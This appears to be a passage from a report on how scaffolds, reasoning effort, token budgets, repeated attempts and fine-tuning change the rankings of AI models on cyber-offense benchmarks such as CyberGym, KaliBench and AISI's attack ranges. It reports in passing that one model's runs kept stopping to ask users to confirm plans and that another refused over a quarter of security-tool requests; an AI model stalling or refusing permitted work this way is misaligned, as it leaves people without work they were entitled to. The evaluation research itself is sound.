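*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures skills that models need to find software vulnerabilities. The agent gets the source code of a real program and must write an input that makes the program take a particular path. Shi, Lin and colleagues ran five models on the same 60 tasks in both Claude Code and Terminus 2, a general-purpose scaffold that they treated as neutral. Each model made one attempt per task, with a checking tool that reported how close an input came to the target path.

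| Model | Terminus 2 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.7% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.0% | 41.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3.7% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.7% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.0% | 30.0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks first in Terminus 2, but GLM-5.2 ranks first in Claude Code. Of the ten pairs of models, seven keep their order, two reverse and one becomes a tie, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.5. An evaluator who used Terminus 2 as a quick test would have started with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though a shortlist of the top two would still have included GLM-5.2.

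Either reversal could be due to chance. GLM-5.2 gained 17 points more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the standard error of that difference is about 11 points. In the other pair, GLM-5.1 ranked above Qwen3.7-Max in Terminus 2 by solving one task when Qwen solved none. Four of the five models solved at most six tasks in Terminus 2, and when a quick test is this hard for the scaffold, one lucky attempt can move a model up a place. Nobody could have predicted from Qwen3.7-Max's score of zero in Terminus 2 that it would gain 30 points in Claude Code.

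SWE-Test also shows the effect of adding a single tool. Seven models ran in Claude Code with and without the checking tool, which raised their average score from 19.3% to 36.4%. The gains were very uneven, with Qwen3.8-Max gaining 5 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gaining 27. Qwen3.8-Max still ranked first because it had been so far ahead, and GLM-5.2 stayed second. Of the 21 pairs of models, 16 kept their order, two reversed, and three were tied in at least one of the two rankings. Both reversals involved Qwen3.7-Max, which led DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 by four tasks without the tool and trailed them by three with it.

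Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Max scored less than half as high in their developers' own scaffolds as in Claude Code. Kimi-K2.6 scored 16.7% in Kimi Code and 35% in Claude Code, and Qwen3.7-Max scored 13.3% in Qwen Coder and 30% in Claude Code. Both models beat GLM-5.1 when all three ran in Claude Code. An evaluator who tried to be fair by running the two models in their developers' scaffolds would have ranked both below GLM-5.1 in Claude Code.

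*KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) gave models 5,000 requests in plain language and asked for the exact command that would carry out each one with a standard security tool. Models worked with no hints, with a list of 20 candidate tools, or with the official documentation for those tools. Supplying documentation, which is a simple form of elicitation and easy for a real user to do, raised the average share of exactly correct commands from 22% to 73%.

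General models gained more from the documentation than models tuned for security did. Without hints, RedSage-Ins, an 8-billion-parameter security model, got 19.7% of commands exactly right, and Qwen3, a general model of the same size run without its reasoning mode, got 18.3%. With a list of tools, RedSage-Ins led by 26.1% to 24.1%. With the documentation, Qwen3 led by 73.1% to 67.2%. On 5,000 requests the standard errors of these differences are below 1 point, so Qwen3's lead with the documentation is well outside chance and the change in order is probably real. The reversal is modest and involves two small models, and Qwen3 with reasoning turned on beat RedSage-Ins in all three conditions.

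KaliBench tested 24 configurations, including three versions of RedSage that its creators had fine-tuned on their own training data. The other 21 make 210 pairs. When the models received the documentation, the ranking by exactly correct commands stayed the same for 173 pairs, reversed for 34 and tied for 3, so Kendall's tau is 0.66. This is one of the better estimates of how much a default ranking of cyber skill can change, although it covers single commands rather than long tasks.

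The leader also changed, from GLM-5.2 to DeepSeek-V3.2. GLM-5.2 ranked first of the 21 models without hints, at 41.3%, but 11th with documentation, at 74.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2 had been second without hints, so a shortlist of the top two would have included it. GLM-5.2 accounts for 10 of the 34 reversals. It is odd that the strongest model without hints gained less from documentation than almost all the others, and a fault in the run or in how the model formats its answers could be responsible.

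Refusals also affected the comparison between Claude Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5 answered only 3,675 of the 5,000 requests and got 60% of those right, ahead of Codex at 56%. If every unanswered request counts as a failure, Claude Opus 5 scores 44% and Codex scores 52%.

In the *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), government evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tested two open-source models, labelled only E and F, on Cybench and on InterCode, a set of 79 easier capture-the-flag tasks. They removed either the command-line tools or the Python tool from the scaffold and ran each task ten times. Scores fell slightly, but neither removal had a statistically significant effect in an analysis of all the results.

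The models worked around missing tools, for example by running commands from inside Python, but the workarounds could take many more tokens. On InterCode, removing the Python tool multiplied Model E's token use by 13 and Model F's by 120. A missing tool might have mattered much more under a tight token budget.

Scores changed during the exercise, but the leading model stayed the same. Model E tended to do better across the experiments, and on InterCode it led by 11, 6 and 12 points under the three prompts the evaluators tried. However, the exercise compared only two models, so only one reversal was possible.

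The transcripts suggest that the two models would respond differently to other changes. Model E's performance fell more than Model F's when it had no command-line tools. The scaffold also cut off 7.4% of Model E's Python output for being too long, compared with 1.7% of Model F's. On tasks it failed, Model F often used a tool for giving up long before it ran out of tokens, while Model E usually kept going. Removing the option to give up could help Model F but would probably do little for Model E.

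Sample size is also a problem for BountyBench, another cyber test that compares several models. It has 40 vulnerabilities from 25 projects, and Shi, Rheem and colleagues consider it limited in scale because people had to prepare every task by hand. As with Cybench, only a very large difference between two models' gains would establish a reversal.

### One model in several scaffolds

Many of the cyber studies that compare scaffolds use only one model, so they can't show a reversal. They can show how much a scaffold changes a score, which gives some idea of how large a lead it could overturn.

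In CyberGym, an earlier test of whether agents can reproduce known vulnerabilities, four agent frameworks running the same model had similar total scores but solved different tasks. The similar totals give some support to default rankings. But because the frameworks had different strengths, switching between them could have raised or lowered a second model's total.

Other comparisons found larger differences. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one model in five scaffolds on 33 of the Cybench tasks. Versions of Claude Code and Codex solved 15 tasks each, two other scaffolds solved 10 each, and the last solved 7. The last was limited to $10 and 100 turns per run, so its score partly reflects a smaller budget. Seven of the eight researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed the combined system that the paper promotes.

 

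The paper argues for combining scaffolds because they solve different tasks, but its two best scaffolds solved the same 15 tasks. A third scaffold added two tasks to that set. The best scaffold scored 24 points higher than the worst, a larger gap than the one between many pairs of leading models. An evaluator who ran one model in the best scaffold and another in the worst could easily rank the two models wrongly.

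*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) compares Claude Code with OpenCode, an open-source alternative, both running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code solved 31 of 70 tasks and OpenCode solved 20. Claude Code alone solved 17 tasks and OpenCode alone solved six; a split this uneven would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time. On one group of 20 tasks, however, OpenCode solved six and Claude Code five.

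CyberGym-E2E is larger, with 615 tasks in its main comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 10.6% of them in Claude Code and 5.4% in OpenHands, a difference much too large to be chance. The other three models ran only in their developers' scaffolds and scored between 19% and 23%, so Sonnet ranked last in either scaffold. It is unknown how those three would have scored in OpenHands, and because they were within 4 points of one another, their order could well be different there.

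A specialised cyber scaffold is not always better than a general one. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) designed several agents for 30 web security tasks and compared them with Claude Code, which solved 19. Their agents did about as well and struggled with the same kinds of task.

Studies of ordinary coding give more support to default rankings. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than noise. Each scaffold also tended to fail in the same ways across models. In the formula for model ability, this suggests a large shared effect, *s*, and small model-specific effects, γ. The number of tokens used per solved task was far less stable, differing by up to 40-fold.

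*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports a similar result for seven models in three scaffolds. Switching scaffolds changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same set-up, except in particular pairings of model and scaffold. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models worked through 58 series of coding requests, and none of three more elaborate scaffolds improved on a minimal one. Between 67% and 90% of the results stayed the same. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, broke working code much more often in all three elaborate scaffolds than in the minimal one.

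These exceptions are a problem for evaluators, who can't tell in advance which pairings will be unusual. Small scaffold effects can also matter when models' scores are close. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a test in which one model's scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds, while twelve models in one scaffold spanned 16.8 points. The choice of model mattered more, but twelve models spread over 16.8 points are on average only 1.5 points apart, so a 4.9-point scaffold effect could move a model past several neighbours if the effect differed between models.

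## Reasoning effort, token budgets and repeated attempts

An evaluator can improve a model's performance without changing the scaffold by letting it think longer before each step, work longer on each task, or make more attempts. All of this costs money, so quick evaluations usually limit it.

### Reasoning effort in CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. The model gets a short description of a flaw and the source code from before the repair, and must produce an input that crashes the unrepaired program but not the repaired one. The researchers ran eleven models in OpenHands with at most 100 steps per task. To save money, they switched off reasoning, the mode in which a model writes out its thinking at length before it acts. The exceptions were GPT-5, which ran at minimal effort, and OpenAI's o4-mini, which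 always reasons and ran at medium effort.

Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 17.9%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 11.9% and GPT-4.1 with 9.4%. GPT-5 solved only 7.7%.

The study then raised reasoning effort for four of the models on a random subset of 300 tasks. At high effort, GPT-5 rose from 7.7% (23 tasks) to 22.0% (66 tasks), while Sonnet 4 improved only slightly. GPT-5 had trailed at least three other models, but its new score was the highest in the study and therefore above Sonnet 4's.

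GPT-5's score rose by 14.3 points with a standard error of 2.8, which is far too much to be chance. Its final lead over Sonnet 4 is much less certain. If reasoning had added nothing to Sonnet 4's 17.9%, GPT-5 would lead by 4.1 points with a standard error of 3.3, and any gain from reasoning would shrink that lead. Confirming a 4.1-point lead would take about 1,490 tasks per model, nearly all of CyberGym. The data are therefore enough to conclude that Sonnet 4's 10-point lead disappeared, but not that GPT-5 is the better model.

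The reversal between GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is better supported. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led by about 4 points on the full set, nearly four standard errors. With reasoning, GPT-5 led by 10 points minus whatever Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained, and Wang and colleagues call the other models' gains modest. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained less than about 4 points, neither lead is likely to be due to chance.

A good objection to treating this as a failure of default rankings is that Wang and his co-authors, to cut costs, ran GPT-5 at minimal effort, the lowest setting OpenAI offered for it. Someone with a hard debugging problem would be unlikely to choose that setting. On this view, the researchers handicapped GPT-5 and then removed the handicap, which shows little about a quick run at ordinary settings.

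The comparison with reasoning on wasn't equal either. GPT-5 ran at high effort, while Sonnet 4 had a thinking budget of only 2,048 tokens. The researchers also disabled Sonnet 4's tool-use feature here, because the Claude models they tested reasoned only after a user's message, not after a tool's output. A more generous set-up might have put Sonnet 4 back in the lead.

Both points weaken the case, but the objection supports default rankings less than it seems. Turning down reasoning is an obvious way to save money on a quick run. A careful team with a budget of more than $40,000 did it, and a shortlist of their top three models would have left out GPT-5. The case supports a fairly narrow conclusion. Because the same low-reasoning setting can remove most of one model's score and barely change another's, evaluators should check what "minimal" or "off" means for each model before ranking them.

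More reasoning doesn't guarantee a high score. At medium effort, o4-mini solved about 2.5% of tasks, largely because its runs kept ending with a request for the user to confirm its plan. Telling it to continue without confirmation might have raised its score more than further reasoning would.

### Larger token budgets

Wang et al. thought 100 steps was enough. Most of Sonnet 4's successes came between steps 20 and 80, and nearly half its runs ended near the limit without a solution. Their conclusion was reasonable for models of mid-2025, but it no longer holds.

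AISI and Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, each reran some of their private cyber tasks with much larger limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens and Irregular 1,000 turns. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only with between 10 million and 50 million tokens. AISI also found that the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Models released from November 2025 onward kept improving at budgets where older ones had begun to level off, and could make productive use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than typical evaluations allowed.

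Those late solutions could change a ranking. If the trailing model produced all of them, it would erase a lead of up to 8 points at 10 million tokens by 50 million. But if the leading model produced most of them, the order would be the same at both budgets. AISI cautioned that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, so the two organisations' results can't show which happened.

McFadyen and colleagues provide better evidence on this point, using AISI's data on ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, from OpenAI's o3 to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Each model made five attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The software summarised earlier work when the context filled up, and it told the model whether it had succeeded.

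All ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, but the threshold for "improving" was low. McFadyen and her co-authors counted a model as improving if its score rose at a rate of at least 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens over the last doubling of the budget. With 355 attempts per model, two successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens are enough to meet that threshold.

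The newer models scored higher at the maximum token budget and also gained more from each increase in budget. Release date had a Kendall's tau of 0.944 with both final score and rate of improvement. For ten models, which form 45 pairs, that value is consistent with one tied pair and one pair out of order. More tokens therefore mostly widened the gaps between generations. An evaluator who compared models released a year apart on a small budget would have identified the better model but underestimated its lead.

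A breakdown by task helps explain the widening. McFadyen and her co-authors counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. The newest model was about 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to have a task of average difficulty within reach. On tasks within reach, the newest model had a success rate about 22 percentage points higher and needed roughly a quarter as many output tokens.

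Still, some of the curves must have crossed. The researchers recorded the token budget at which each model's success rate first passed 5%. Newer models tended to pass 5% on fewer tokens, but the relationship was loose, with a tau of −0.36. For these ten models, that works out at 14 pairs in which the newer model needed more tokens than the older one to pass 5%. The newer model was ahead in nearly all of those pairs by the time the budget reached 50 million tokens, so at least a dozen of the 45 pairs changed order as the budget grew.

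The problem for quick rankings is probably smaller than that number suggests. The older model's lead began when it had solved only about 5% of attempts, and the lead may have been tiny and brief. A quick run with a few million tokens could be past most of these crossings. The crossings that would matter are between models of similar age. Ten releases in a year are about six weeks apart on average, and a tau across the whole year gives little assurance about the order of neighbouring releases.

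AISI deliberately allows models only 2.5 million tokens per task in one of its main measures. The measure, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. AISI keeps the limit so that results stay comparable over time, and because without it the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a length. AISI acknowledges that recent models benefit disproportionately from a higher limit.

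Six tasks in that set would take an expert eight hours or more. With the small budget, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, while GPT-5.5 solved five that consistently. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt, so the two models tied at the maximum score on these tasks.

Rankings compiled from published scores are also hard to interpret because readers often can't tell what budget produced each score. McFadyen and her co-authors looked at 61 published sources for five non-cyber and two cyber benchmarks. Of these, 42 gave no token limit and 34 didn't state how many independent attempts each task received. Two developers' scores on the same benchmark may therefore come from very different budgets.

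### When more tokens don't help

The same study tested six models without tools on 100 hard questions from HealthBench, a test of medical conversations scored using doctors' marking criteria. Raising the token limit from a typical 16,000 to 10 million increased scores by only 0.3 points on average, and every model's score had levelled off within the typical budget.

This might be because medical questions depend more on a model's existing knowledge, while a cyber task rewards exploring a system and testing ideas. McFadyen and her co-authors also suggest that their scaffold may not have suited the test, or that the small model that applied the marking criteria may have been unable to recognise better answers.

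If a larger budget adds almost nothing to any model's score, it can't reorder models that are more than a fraction of a point apart. That supports using small budgets for tests of this type. However, release date barely predicted the order on HealthBench. Tau was 0.067, which with six models means the newer model scored higher in eight pairs and lower in seven. An evaluator therefore couldn't rank models by release date on HealthBench, although they could on the cyber tasks.

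Cyber tasks don't always respond to larger token budgets differently from tasks in other fields. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test computer and software work, the largest budgets in common use were already 7 million and 16 million tokens, and going beyond them added only 1.3 and 0.3 points, respectively. The effect of a larger budget depends on whether a quick run stops while the models are still making progress, which varies by test.

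### Long attacks on simulated networks

Cyber ranges need the largest budgets, and they provide examples of both very stable and very uncertain rankings.

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, simulates a well-defended company network with no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. An infrastructure fault cut one other run short. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

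Chance can't plausibly explain that difference. Even if Sol had made only two attempts, two failures against 11 successes would give a p-value of 0.013 in Fisher's exact test. Sol failed even though a configuration error made the range easier than AISI planned by giving the models more access at the start. A better scaffold or a larger token budget might get Sol through some runs, but it couldn't overtake a model that succeeds every time unless that model got worse.

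Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-6 Astra with Sol on short challenges that each test one skill. GPT-6 Astra led by 100% to 94% on simulated network attacks and by 100% to 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and the two were almost level on evading detection, at 52% and 51%. The short challenges ranked the models in the same order as the longer tests but badly understated the gap between them.

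Both Astra models succeeded in every run on Zero Energy, so their success rates don't rank them. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A limit of $200 per run would have stopped at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs and fewer than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's. The two models' success rates would differ only at budgets like this one, which are too small for both models to finish every run.

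The Last Ones is the 32-step simulated company network from AISI's cost figures earlier. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to solve it. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview solved it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. This gap is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.37, meaning that if the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time.

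With ten runs per model, even a result of 6 successes to 1 would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. An evaluator would need about 40 runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 60% and 30%. At the $85 per run that AISI paid with Claude Opus, 40 runs would cost $3,400 per model for a single range.

Earlier results for the same two models show how unstable the comparison is. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported 3 successes in 10 for Mythos Preview and 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview's score then rose from 3 to 6 when AISI received a newer version of the model. That increase equals the later gap between the two models and is just as compatible with chance.

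The order was the opposite on AISI's hardest short tasks, where GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today. Because the tasks changed as well as the budget, this isn't a rank reversal under stronger elicitation. The 2.8-point gap also may not reflect a real difference between the models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* had put the earlier version of Mythos Preview at 73% on expert-level tasks, 4.4 points above its later score.

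Two models that perform equally well on short tasks can perform differently on a long one. On AISI's short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. On The Last Ones, a longer task, it reached only about the level of the older Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A larger token budget alone doesn't seem to explain the gap, because GLM-5.2 still kept up on the short tasks at 50 million tokens. The length of the attack probably matters more, since one early mistake can spoil every later step.

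Curves that seem to cross at the largest token budgets can also be misleading. In AISI's chart for The Last Ones, the results for Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5 are averages of 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that. The drop in runs can make a curve jump or flatten with no change in how well the model uses its budget.

### Why repeated attempts can change the order

Longer attempts mostly favoured the models that were already ahead. Repeated attempts can favour the model behind, and simple arithmetic shows why.

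Suppose model A can solve 40% of the tasks, with a 0.9 chance of success on each attempt, and has no chance at the rest. Model B can solve 70% of them, but with only a 0.3 chance per attempt. If a model can solve a share *r* of the tasks with a chance *p* per attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@n = *r* × (1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>).

| Attempts per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
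| 1 | 36% | 21% |
| 2 | 40% | 36% |
| 3 | 40% | 46% |
| 5 | 40% | 58% |
| 10 | 40% | 68% |

Model A leads comfortably after one attempt, but by the third attempt it has solved nearly every task it ever will, and Model B has passed it. A one-attempt score depends on both how many tasks a model can solve and how reliably it solves them, but reliability stops affecting the score when models get many attempts.

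B can overtake A only because it has the better chance at some tasks. If A had the better chance at every task, it would lead at any number of attempts, because 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup> increases with *p*. CAISI's formula for model ability assumes that the more able model has the better chance at every task. A genuine reversal between pass@1 and pass@10 would therefore be evidence that one ability number can't describe both models.

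Evaluators often run five attempts per task and report the average, which hides this. The average estimates pass@1 more precisely, but A would still appear to lead by 36% to 21%. To see B's potential, the evaluator has to count the tasks that each model solved at least once. If a model solved a task in *c* of *N* attempts, the estimated chance that *n* of those attempts would include a success is

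1 − C(*N* − *c*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Averaging this over all tasks gives pass@n for any *n* up to *N*. It costs nothing extra once the runs exist.

A stricter success criterion can reverse the ranking again. To rule out flukes, McFadyen and her co-authors counted a task as achievable only if a model succeeded at least twice in five attempts. By that rule A would lead B by 40% to 33%, although B leads by 58% to 40% on pass@5. The rule makes sense for measuring dependable skill, but an attacker may need only one success.

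The numbers for A and B are invented, and real models may rarely differ this much. McFadyen and colleagues have some evidence that repeated attempts help older models more than newer ones. On five non-cyber benchmarks, they compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same number of tokens in total. The table compares the gain from splitting tokens this way with the gain from raising the token limit above common levels.

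| Benchmark | Gain from a higher token limit | Gain from ten attempts instead of one |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.3 | 28.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.3 | 2.8 |

The gains are in points, averaged over six models. In the last column, a HealthBench answer counts as a success if it scored above the overall median, so the two HealthBench figures aren't on the same scale. Even so, repeated attempts raised scores most on the test where longer attempts barely helped.

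On all five benchmarks, the newer models gained less from the ten attempts. The correlation between gain and release date ranged from −0.33 on SWE-Bench Pro to −0.73 on Terminal-Bench. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the three newest of the six models did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long one, because each short attempt had only a tenth of the budget.

This contrasts with the finding on token budgets, since extra attempts shrink the gaps between generations and make it easier for an older model to catch up. But the correlations are rough because they come from only six models from two developers. None of the five benchmarks is a cyber test, although Terminal-Bench is fairly close to one. The gaps on these benchmarks narrow, but that doesn't necessarily mean the models change rank.

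Splitting the token budget across attempts also has a drawback on long tasks. Ten attempts began to outperform one at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, but not until 5 to 10 million on Terminal-Bench and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. An agent that has to explore a system first needs enough tokens in each attempt to make progress. On a cyber range, ten short attempts could easily do worse than one long one.

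Repeated attempts also complicate comparisons between scaffolds. In CyberGym, Wang and his co-authors compared four scaffolds that together solved 18.4% of tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone. But combining four scaffolds also means counting four attempts at each task, and four runs in one scaffold would have raised the total too. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the gain came from using different scaffolds.

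### Choosing the right attempt

A best-of-n score can't exceed pass@n, because a successful attempt counts only if the selector picks it. The two scores are equal only if the selector picks a successful attempt whenever there is one.

Suppose that models A and B from the earlier example each get ten attempts, and that the selector accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, then picks at random among the answers it accepted.

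| Wrong answers the selector accepts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 68% |
| 20% | 39% | 48% |
| 50% | 38% | 32% |
| All | 36% | 21% |

If the selector accepts every answer, it is picking an attempt at random, and each model's score drops to its score for a single attempt. A poor selector lowers B's score far more, because most of B's attempts are wrong even on tasks it can solve. B stays ahead only while the selector accepts fewer than about 35% of wrong answers. Two evaluators could give the same models ten attempts each and rank them differently because one had a better selector.

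McFadyen and her co-authors measured how much models gain from reliable feedback on their answers. In some runs, the model was told whether each answer was right and could try again. In others, it was told only that its answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 and 13. In both conditions, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. When the researchers instead counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, because models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. In a small pilot, having a language model choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

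Many cyber tasks have a nearly perfect check for success. In a capture-the-flag task, an attempt succeeds if the answer matches a hidden string. CyberGym compiles its programs with sanitizers, which stop the program and report an error when it misuses memory, so the agent can run its input, see whether the program crashed and try again. Pass@n is therefore a fair estimate of what a patient attacker could achieve on such tasks, which strengthens the case for ranking cyber models on several attempts.

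Even a crash doesn't prove that an attempt succeeded. Wang and his co-authors found 759 inputs that crashed both the unrepaired program and the repaired version, which meant that the inputs had triggered another flaw or that the repair was incomplete. CyberGym scored those as failures, although an agent that saw only the unrepaired program would have had good reason to stop and report success.

Biology answers are usually harder to check, so pass@10 can overstate how much a model would help a user. A ranking based on pass@10 may therefore favour a model whose good answers the user would never find.

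## Fine-tuning before the test

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, unlike better scaffolds, larger token budgets and repeated attempts. If an evaluator trains every model on the same examples of a task before the test, those that had seen little of that kind of task should gain the most, and some may overtake models that beat them in a quick run.

### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this uneven preparation "training on the test task". It differs from training on leaked answers because a model can benefit from practice on similar material, such as multiple-choice questions in the same format, without seeing any of the test's questions.

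Suppose that a model's score, on the logistic scale that CAISI uses, depends on its ability, *a*, plus its familiarity with the kind of task, *f*. Model A's lead over model B in a quick run is

(*a*<sub>A</sub> − *a*<sub>B</sub>) + (*f*<sub>A</sub> − *f*<sub>B</sub>).

Now suppose that fine-tuning moves every model's familiarity a share *c* of the way towards the same high level, *F*. A's lead becomes

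(*a*<sub>A</sub> − *a*<sub>B</sub>) + (1 − *c*)(*f*<sub>A</sub> − *f*<sub>B</sub>).

If *c* is 1, only ability separates the models. If *c* is lower, some of the difference in preparation remains.

For example, suppose A has ability 0 and familiarity 1, B has ability 0.5 and familiarity 0, and *F* is 1.5. On tasks of average difficulty, A leads B by 73% to 62% in the quick run. Fine-tuning that closes half the distance between each model's familiarity and *F* brings both models to 78%, and closing all of it puts B ahead by 88% to 82%.

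Using fine-tuned scores to compare models' existing skill assumes that all models learn equally fast. If they don't, the scores also measure how quickly each model learns. That is a flaw in a measure of existing skill, but learning speed would also matter to an attacker who intends to retrain the model.

Differences in preparation can produce large gaps in scores. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compares a small Llama model with a version that other researchers had tuned for mathematical reasoning. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the published scores were 0.6% for the original and 50.0% for the tuned version. After Wang and Heckel gave both models the same short training, the original scored 40.5% and the tuned version 46.3%. Most of the initial 49-point gap had come from the original model's unfamiliarity with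 the task.

### Agreement between benchmarks

The largest test of equal fine-tuning is Zhang and colleagues' study of 61 open-weight models. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi families and ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The 24 benchmarks covered language understanding, common sense, general question answering, science, mathematics and medicine. None measured a hazardous skill or required a model to act as an agent.

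The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They used a separate set of questions to choose the best version of each.

Before fine-tuning, the average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks was 0.52, so about 76% of model pairs had the same order on both. After fine-tuning, it was 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Tau still rose from 0.58 to 0.77 when the researchers treated statistically insignificant differences as ties, so chance differences between close scores don't explain the improvement.

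Much of the agreement after fine-tuning comes from comparing large models with small ones. It was far lower among models of similar size.

| Parameters | Average tau, default | Average tau, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
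| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, tau was only 0.28 even after fine-tuning, so just 64% of model pairs had the same order on two benchmarks. These figures are rough because some groups had as few as five models, but equal fine-tuning seems to have helped less with closely matched models than the headline figure suggests.

### The same benchmark before and after

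Zhang and colleagues don't report how closely a benchmark's default ranking matches its fine-tuned ranking, either in the main paper or the appendices.

The reported averages set a minimum for how many model pairs changed order after fine-tuning. On average, the share of pairs that two benchmarks ranked differently fell from about 24% to 12%. Reversing a pair on one benchmark can remove at most one disagreement, so there must have been at least 12 reversals per 100 pairs across the two benchmarks, or at least 6% of pairs on an average benchmark. The true share could be much higher, because reversing a pair on both benchmarks doesn't change whether they agree.

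The paper also ranks all 61 models, before and after fine-tuning, on what appears to be NQ-Open, a set of factual questions. The order reverses for 465 of the 1,830 pairs, or 25%, which gives a tau of 0.49. The count is approximate because the researchers rearranged models with statistically similar scores to match a second benchmark as closely as possible.

Google's Gemma-2-9B was first in both the default and final rankings, so an evaluator who started with the default leader would have been right. But a shortlist of the default top five would have included only three of the final top five. It would have missed the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, which rose from 17th to second, and that of Qwen2.5-14B, which rose from 24th to fourth.

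Of the 465 reversals, 304 involve at least one of 16 models from two older generations of Alibaba's Qwen family (1.5 and 2). All 16 ranked 35th or lower by default. Qwen1.5-14B rose from 50th, just behind a version of GPT-2 with 335 million parameters, to 14th after fine-tuning. Among the other 45 models, tau is 0.67.

An evaluator might have noticed this problem without fine-tuning. When a 14-billion-parameter model scores below a much older model about one-fortieth its size, the most likely explanation is that the larger model was answering in the wrong format. Comparing default scores with training compute is an easy way to catch such cases.

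NQ-Open is also an extreme case, because its default ranking agreed least with those of the other benchmarks. Its average tau with them was 0.23, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.74. The share of pairs that reverse on a typical benchmark is therefore probably below 25%, though it can't be below 6% on average.

### Fine-tuning without a training set

Many tests of hazardous skills have no training set, and the choice of training data can distort the result. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets, its score on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points. Giving every model the same data is therefore only partly fair, because a different dataset might have suited another model better.

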